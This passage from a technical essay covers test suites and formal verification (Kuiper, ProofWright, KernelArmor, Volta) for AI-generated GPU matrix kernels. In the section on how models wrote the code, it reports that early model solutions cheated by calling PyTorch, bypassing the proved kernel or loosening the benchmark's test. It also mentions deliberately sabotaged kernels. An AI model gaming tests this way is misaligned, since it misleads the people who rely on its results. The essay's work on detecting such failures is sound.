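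The check can miss small faults whose effect falls below that threshold. At M = N = K = 4,096 with inputs between 0 and 1, the √K estimate gives a rounding error of about 0.004 in each output. A row of 4,096 such errors adds up to about 64 × 0.004 = 0.25 in Cx, so ε can't be much smaller than that. One missing product in one output also gives σ ≈ 0.25, and the check misses it about 68% of the time. Comparing the outputs one by one would catch it easily. If the kernel leaves eight columns at zero, σ is about 2,900 and the chance of a miss in any one row is below one in 10,000.

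The whole-number inputs remove this difficulty. For dimensions up to 16,384, the suite can choose each element of x from the whole numbers 0 to 65,535 and compute both sides in fp64. No intermediate value exceeds 2⁵⁰, and fp64 represents every whole number up to 2⁵³ exactly, so any difference between the two sides is an error in C. The chance of missing an error is then at most one in 65,536, by the argument about xⱼ.

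### Testing both sides of each branch

The kernel's code may contain branches that the list of sizes doesn't reach. Suppose the wrapper chooses among four paths:

```
if M ≤ 16:                                    narrow kernel
else if K ≥ 4096 and fewer than 100 tiles:    split-K
else if A and B allow 16-byte loads:          wide loads
otherwise:                                    single loads
```

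The suite needs sizes on both sides of each threshold: M = 16 and 17, K = 4,095 and 4,096, and outputs of 99 and 100 tiles. The tile tests could use outputs of 1,152 by 1,408 and 1,280 by 1,280, with K = 4,096. The layouts already cover both sides of the last branch.

Each path also needs tests with sizes that don't divide evenly. Of the 121 pairwise tests, nine reach the split-K path, all with K = 16,384. Since 32 divides 16,384, none of them tests how split-K handles a remainder. Adding tests with K = 4,097 and K = 16,381 covers that case.

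Some branches aren't visible in the kernel's source. Triton, for example, can compile separate versions of a kernel for arguments that equal 1 or are multiples of 16.

The test program should record which GPU kernels ran and report any path that no test reached, because a passing output isn't enough. KernelMutate examined a normalisation kernel that used its custom code only for small arrays, so a test on a large array could pass without running that code.

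Reading the code can suggest useful extra tests, but they shouldn't replace the general ones. The source-guided version of KernelMutate gives at most about 70% of its budget to tests suggested by risky patterns in the code. In an offline comparison on 75 planted faults that had survived five random draws, the eight tests with the best overall record matched 51 faults, while eight tests chosen by fault type matched 48.

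### How many random tests are enough

If a defect affects a fraction p of the sampled sizes, and every test at an affected size fails, then n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the kernel is wrong whenever K is 64 or less. If the tester draws K evenly from 1 to 4,096, each test has a 1/64 chance of exposing the defect, and 100 tests miss it with probability (63/64)¹⁰⁰, or about 21%. Reducing that probability below 1% takes 293 tests. The suite draws powers of two instead, which raises the chance per test to about one half, so seven tests are enough.

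By the same formula, if all 200 random tests pass, p is probably below 1.5%, because a defect with p = 1.5% would escape 200 tests only about 5% of the time. But p depends on how the tester samples sizes, so a defect at a size the tester rarely samples could still affect every call in a program that always uses that size.

### The whole suite

| Group | Sizes and layouts | Tests | Faults it is meant to find |
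|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 11 values each of M, N and K; four layouts each for A and B | 121 | Tile edges, tails, alignment, strides |
| Empty | Every combination with a zero | 7 | Failed launches, unwritten zeros |
| Very long arrays | Two dimensions of 46,341, the third 1 | 3 | 32-bit positions |
| Branches | Both sides of three thresholds; K = 4,097 and 16,381 for split-K | 8 | Errors on rarely used paths |
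| Refusals | Different inner dimensions, fp64 input, an array in CPU memory | 3 | Wrong answers where an error is required |
| Random | Powers of two with random exponents, rounded down | 200 | Anything the lists leave out |

Every test except the refusals uses guards and an output filled with NaNs beforehand, and runs once with whole-number inputs and once with fractions. The pairwise, empty and branch tests also run under memcheck and initcheck, which are too slow to use on every test.

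The model can see the declared domain and the kinds of test, since it needs both to write a general kernel. The tester should keep back the random seed and a further set of sizes of each kind:

- **Near other tile edges:** M or N of 383, 385 or 641, and K of 161 or 2,047.
- **With different alignment:** 1,532, which is divisible by 4 but not by 8.
- **Above the largest pairwise values:** M or N of 6,007, and K of 20,001.

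Now that these numbers are in print, they could end up in a prompt or a model's training data, so a tester should draw new ones from the same groups. The hidden tests should measure time as well as correctness, as they did in Gallego's experiments.

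## Proving a kernel correct at every size

The suite in the previous section runs 342 tests in a domain of about 280 trillion shapes. A proof can cover the whole domain without running the kernel because it treats M, N and K as symbols. A program called a verifier checks that the proof holds for any M, N and K that meet stated conditions, called preconditions. Algebra similarly shows that (n + 1)² = n² + 2n + 1 without trying any value of n.

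### The argument for tiled multiplication

The earlier kernel, once repaired with rounded-up tile counts and bounds checks, uses 32 by 32 tiles. With tile length T = 32, its loop takes ⌈K/T⌉ steps along K. The proof has to show that the kernel computes the right sums, writes every output exactly once, and never reads or writes outside an array's bounds.

For the sums, the proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before a loop starts and stays true after every step. For the thread that computes C[i, j], it is:

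after t steps, total = the sum of the first min(t·T, K) products A[i, k]·B[k, j]

Before the loop, t = 0 and the total is 0, the sum of no products, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds after t steps, so that the total is the sum of the first min(t·T, K) products. The next step covers the T values of k from t·T to t·T + T − 1. Those below K add their products, and the rest add 0 · 0, so the total is now the sum of the first min((t + 1)·T, K) products. After ⌈K/T⌉ steps, t·T is at least K, so the minimum is K and the sum is complete. With K = 1000 and T = 32, the total includes 992 products after 31 steps, and the last step adds the remaining eight products and 24 zeros.

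The proof relies on each thread reading the numbers that other threads have just copied to shared memory. One barrier in the loop makes the threads wait until the copying has finished, and the other stops a fast thread from overwriting the shared arrays while a slower one is still reading them. The proof fails if either barrier is missing.

The kernel writes each output exactly once. Dividing the row index i by 32 gives one quotient and one remainder, which identify one tile and one row within it. Rounding up the number of tiles guarantees that this tile exists. The same argument applies to the column index j. Two outputs never share a position in memory, because i·N + j determines both i and j when j is less than N.

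If i is at most M − 1 and j is at most N − 1, then i·N + j is at most (M − 1)·N + N − 1 = MN − 1, the last position in C, so the index stays in bounds. The checks on the loads likewise keep the indices into A and B in bounds.

The proof holds for all M ≥ 1, N ≥ 1 and K ≥ 0. (If M or N is 0, CUDA rejects the empty launch.) Positions in the proof are whole numbers with no upper limit. If the kernel stores them as signed 32-bit integers, the proof also needs the precondition that MN, MK and KN are each at most 2³¹.

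### Where the proof fails without the tail mask

Suppose someone deletes the two comparisons with K from the loads. At K = 1000, the last step then adds the 24 extra products described earlier, and the proof would have to show that they sum to zero. No precondition implies this, so the invariant fails at that step.

The bounds argument fails too. With M = K = 1000, a thread for row 999 reads column 31·32 + 8 = 1000, at position 999·1000 + 1000 = 1,000,000, but the last position in A is 999,999. Some verifiers return numbers like these as a counterexample.

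The author can restore the comparisons or add a precondition that K is a multiple of 32. With that precondition, the unmasked kernel can be proved correct, but the proof covers only one in every 32 values of K.

### Kuiper

Kuiper is a framework for writing a GPU kernel and its proof together. It is built on F\*, a programming language with its own verifier. The programmer states what must hold before and after the kernel runs and supplies the loop invariants. F\* turns these into logical formulas, which an automatic solver tries to prove, and Kuiper then translates the program into CUDA. Each thread also needs permission for the memory it uses. In a matrix product, all threads share permission to read A and B, while each thread owns one element of C. Two threads can't own the same element, which rules out races (conflicting memory accesses with no barrier between them).

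In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) used Kuiper to produce solutions proved correct for all 100 Level 1 tasks in KernelBench. Later work calls this collection KuiperBench.

Their introductory example is a matrix multiplication with one thread per output. The plain CUDA version starts MN/1024 (rounded down) blocks of 1,024 threads, so at M = N = 1000 it leaves the last 576 outputs unwritten. It is correct only if MN is a multiple of 1,024, and the code does not enforce this.

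In the Kuiper version, the sizes are symbols m, n and k, and the loop invariant is the one above, except that each step adds a single product. The programmer must also prove that the threads together produce the whole of C, so the proof would fail if the kernel missed a strip. The number format and memory layout are also symbols, so the same proof covers several formats and layouts.

### Wrong kernels accepted, correct ones rejected

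Martínez and Sorensen base their case for proofs partly on failures in KernelBench's tests. They examined the softmax task, whose test accepts an array of zeros as correct.

Three more wrong kernels passed. One lacked a barrier and had a race, which NVIDIA's race checker flagged. Another skipped half the outputs, and the third stored every value one place too far to the right. On a smaller matrix, the last two had errors of up to 0.00077 and 0.00065, well above the tolerance of 0.0001, so a test at that size would have caught them.

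In the other direction, the textbook multiplication kernel failed KernelBench's matrix-vector task, where K is about a million. Its largest difference from PyTorch was 53.5. Compensated summation, which tracks the rounding error and adds it back, reduced this to about 0.03. These differences fit outputs much larger than the order-one values Martínez and Sorensen describe. With inputs between 0 and 1, the outputs would average about 262,000. At that size, the tolerance is about 26, and neighbouring fp32 numbers are 0.016 to 0.03 apart.

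Five generated Triton kernels for matrix products also failed at a tolerance of 0.0001 and passed at 0.001. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, Triton by default rounds fp32 inputs to TF32 before multiplying. Switching to full fp32 made all five pass at 0.0001. The original five count as correct only if the user accepts TF32 precision.

### How models wrote the code and the proofs

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 wrote nearly all the Kuiper code, while one of the two researchers planned and reviewed the work. For each task, the model first wrote a kernel, translated it to CUDA and ran KernelBench's tests. At this stage it could leave proofs unfinished by using `admit`, which makes the verifier accept a statement without proof. Once the kernel passed, the model wrote the specification, invariants and proofs, and revised them using the verifier's error messages.

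Most of the effort went into reusable parts. Mean squared error, for example, applies a function to each pair of elements, adds up the results and divides. Once the model had proved this sequence correct, three other loss functions took about 60 lines each.

Some early solutions also cheated by calling PyTorch, bypassing the proved kernel, or replacing KernelBench's test with a looser one. The researchers banned these tricks, searched the code for `admit` and similar commands, and reviewed every solution.

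All 100 solutions passed both the verifier and KernelBench's tests, but a few technical lemmas about memory access still rely on `admit`. The paper reports neither cost nor the success rate per attempt. Because humans guided the model, the 100 out of 100 result doesn't measure what a model can do alone. The kernels are not yet as fast as hand-tuned CUDA, although experts have written matrix multiplication kernels in Kuiper that compete with cuBLAS.

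For simple operations such as ReLU, the specification requires the exact floating-point result. There are 14 such tasks according to the paper's text, but 22 according to its appendix. For the other tasks, including every matrix product, the output must approximate the real-number answer, but the specification sets no limit on the error.

### ProofWright and KernelArmor

Most generated kernels are already in CUDA, and rewriting them in Kuiper takes work. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo et al., 2025) instead used a model to add annotations to existing CUDA code, which VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs, then checked. The system proved 74 of 100 Level 1 kernels free of memory errors and races, taking about three minutes each on average. In another 17 cases the annotations looked reasonable, but the solver was unstable, so small, harmless changes decided whether a proof succeeded.

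ProofWright also proved that 14 kernels compute the right function, all simple ones in which each thread produces one output. It could not prove this for kernels that sum across threads. The proofs treat array sizes as symbols, but the model often fixed the number of threads per block, for example at 256, to make the proof easier. Those proofs hold only for launches with that block size.

One of the paper's examples shows why such conditions matter. A sigmoid kernel handles four numbers at a time, and the paper reports a race between blocks when the length N is not a multiple of 4. But in the printed code, each block starts its share of the leftover numbers one block length after the previous block. There are at most three leftovers, so two blocks can race only if a block has one or two threads, which is fewer than ordinary launch settings use.

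A later system, *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026), supports more of CUDA, including Tensor Cores and library calls. It proved 89 of the same 100 kernels safe. Of 740 newer implementations, it proved 84 safe and reported possible bugs in 582, mostly integer overflows and misaligned accesses. For example, one pooling kernel computes b·C + c in 32 bits, which overflows at image b = 65,536 with C = 32,768 channels. KernelArmor considers every input that a kernel's wrapper accepts, so many of the 582 kernels may be correct at every size they were written for.

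KernelArmor was also tested inside an optimisation loop, where Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 11 tasks, seven times each. In one version, the loop accepted a new best kernel only if KernelArmor could prove it safe. All 77 final kernels from this version had safety proofs, compared with only 12 of 77 from an unrestricted loop, and they kept 99% of the unrestricted kernels' speed. The defects reported in the unrestricted kernels occur only at shapes outside the benchmark. For example, one layer-normalisation kernel writes outside its shared array at a batch size of 257.

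### Equivalence checkers

Volta, an equivalence checker by Driscoll and colleagues, compares a kernel with a reference. It gives every input number a symbol, runs both kernels on the symbols and compares the resulting formulas. This covers all input values, but the sizes must be fixed. Claude Code wrote three matrix-multiplication kernels, and Volta proved each equivalent to the reference in under a minute, with M, N and K all set to 4,096.

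Volta's evaluation also compares only the first thread block of each kernel. At M = N = K = 1000, that block would run the tail along K but none of the partial tiles at the edges of C, which belong to other blocks. Checking those blocks would take more computation.

Volta treats the inputs as real numbers. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) instead models fp32 arithmetic in the proof checker Lean and uses VerCors to prove safety. In the paper's example, the array length is a symbol rather than a fixed number. On 30 tasks, Claude Opus 5 proved all its kernels equivalent to the reference and 22 of them also safe.

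This method catches differences that real-number proofs miss. It rejected a softmax kernel by GPT-5.6 Terra because the kernel's maximum function dropped NaNs. But the specification fixes the order of addition, so the method would not accept a legitimate split-K kernel as equivalent. It also checks a sequential translation of each kernel, so its results depend on that translation being faithful.

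| System | Sizes | What it proves | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuiper | Symbolic | Safety and the right function | Mostly real numbers |
| ProofWright | Symbolic arrays, often fixed blocks | Safety; the right function for element-wise kernels | Mostly integers or real numbers |
| KernelArmor | Symbolic, within stated preconditions | Safety only | Not applicable |
| Browne and colleagues | Symbolic in the printed example | Safety and exact equivalence | fp32 |
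| Volta | Fixed | Equivalence and no races, in one block | Real numbers |

### What a proof leaves out

A kernel can be proved correct over the real numbers and still be numerically inaccurate. In the matrix-vector task, the simple sum and the compensated sum satisfy the same Kuiper specification, but their results differed from PyTorch's by 53.5 and 0.03 respectively. Such a proof could also accept a kernel that masks only B along K, because real arithmetic has no NaNs, which are the reason both operands need masks.

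The specification can be wrong. The ProofWright paper prints a ReLU kernel that returns x + |x|/2 instead of (x + |x|)/2, so an input of 2 gives 3. The annotation contains the same mistake, so the kernel satisfies its specification. This may be only a printing error, but a verifier cannot check a specification against what its author intended. A specification can also allow surprising behaviour. Kuiper's mean-squared-error function overwrites its array of predictions, which its specification openly allows, so a caller who needs them again must make a copy first.

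Preconditions can exclude the difficult sizes, for example by requiring K to be a multiple of 32. If the preconditions contradict each other, no input satisfies them all, and any kernel passes verification. Chatterjee and Zagieboylo's team ran basic checks for this.

The proof also depends on the verifier, the translation to CUDA, NVIDIA's compiler and the GPU. In the Kuiper study, a small amount of unproved C++ code passes the arrays and sizes to each kernel. If that code swapped M and N, the program would be wrong even though the proof was still valid. *Source-to-Source Transformations for GPU Code Generation* (2026) adds that Kuiper doesn't guarantee that a kernel finishes, because threads could wait forever at a barrier.

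None of these proofs covers speed, so they would not reveal a slowdown like that of the Fourier kernel in Gallego's experiments.

### Is testing inadequate?

Martínez and Sorensen call testing "hopelessly inadequate" for generated kernels. They are right that tests can't rule out deliberate sabotage. A kernel could behave correctly until a secret number appears in its input, and a test would catch this only if its input happened to include that number. Some size errors are almost as hard to trigger. KernelArmor rejected one kernel because a product overflowed at about 134 million rows.

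Martínez and Sorensen's evidence from KernelBench supports a narrower claim. Testing on a smaller matrix exposes two of the three wrong softmax kernels, and a race checker finds the third. The layer-normalisation error appears at size 257, which is in the test suite above. The false rejects come from the tolerance and the chosen precision, and Kuiper's specifications don't define how much error is acceptable. Martínez and Sorensen still ran KernelBench's tests on every proved kernel.

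Proofs of memory safety are already practical. KernelArmor used about $3.58 of model time per implementation in its main evaluation. In the optimisation loop, a check took a median of 12 minutes, and the final kernels lost about 1% of their speed. Proving that a fast kernel computes the right function at every size is harder, and the published results cover mainly single operations. A developer of a general kernel can now prove memory safety with symbolic sizes, but still needs tests for rounding and speed. Symbolic sizes add little for a kernel declared for one shape, where a fixed-size checker like Volta can cover all the input values instead.
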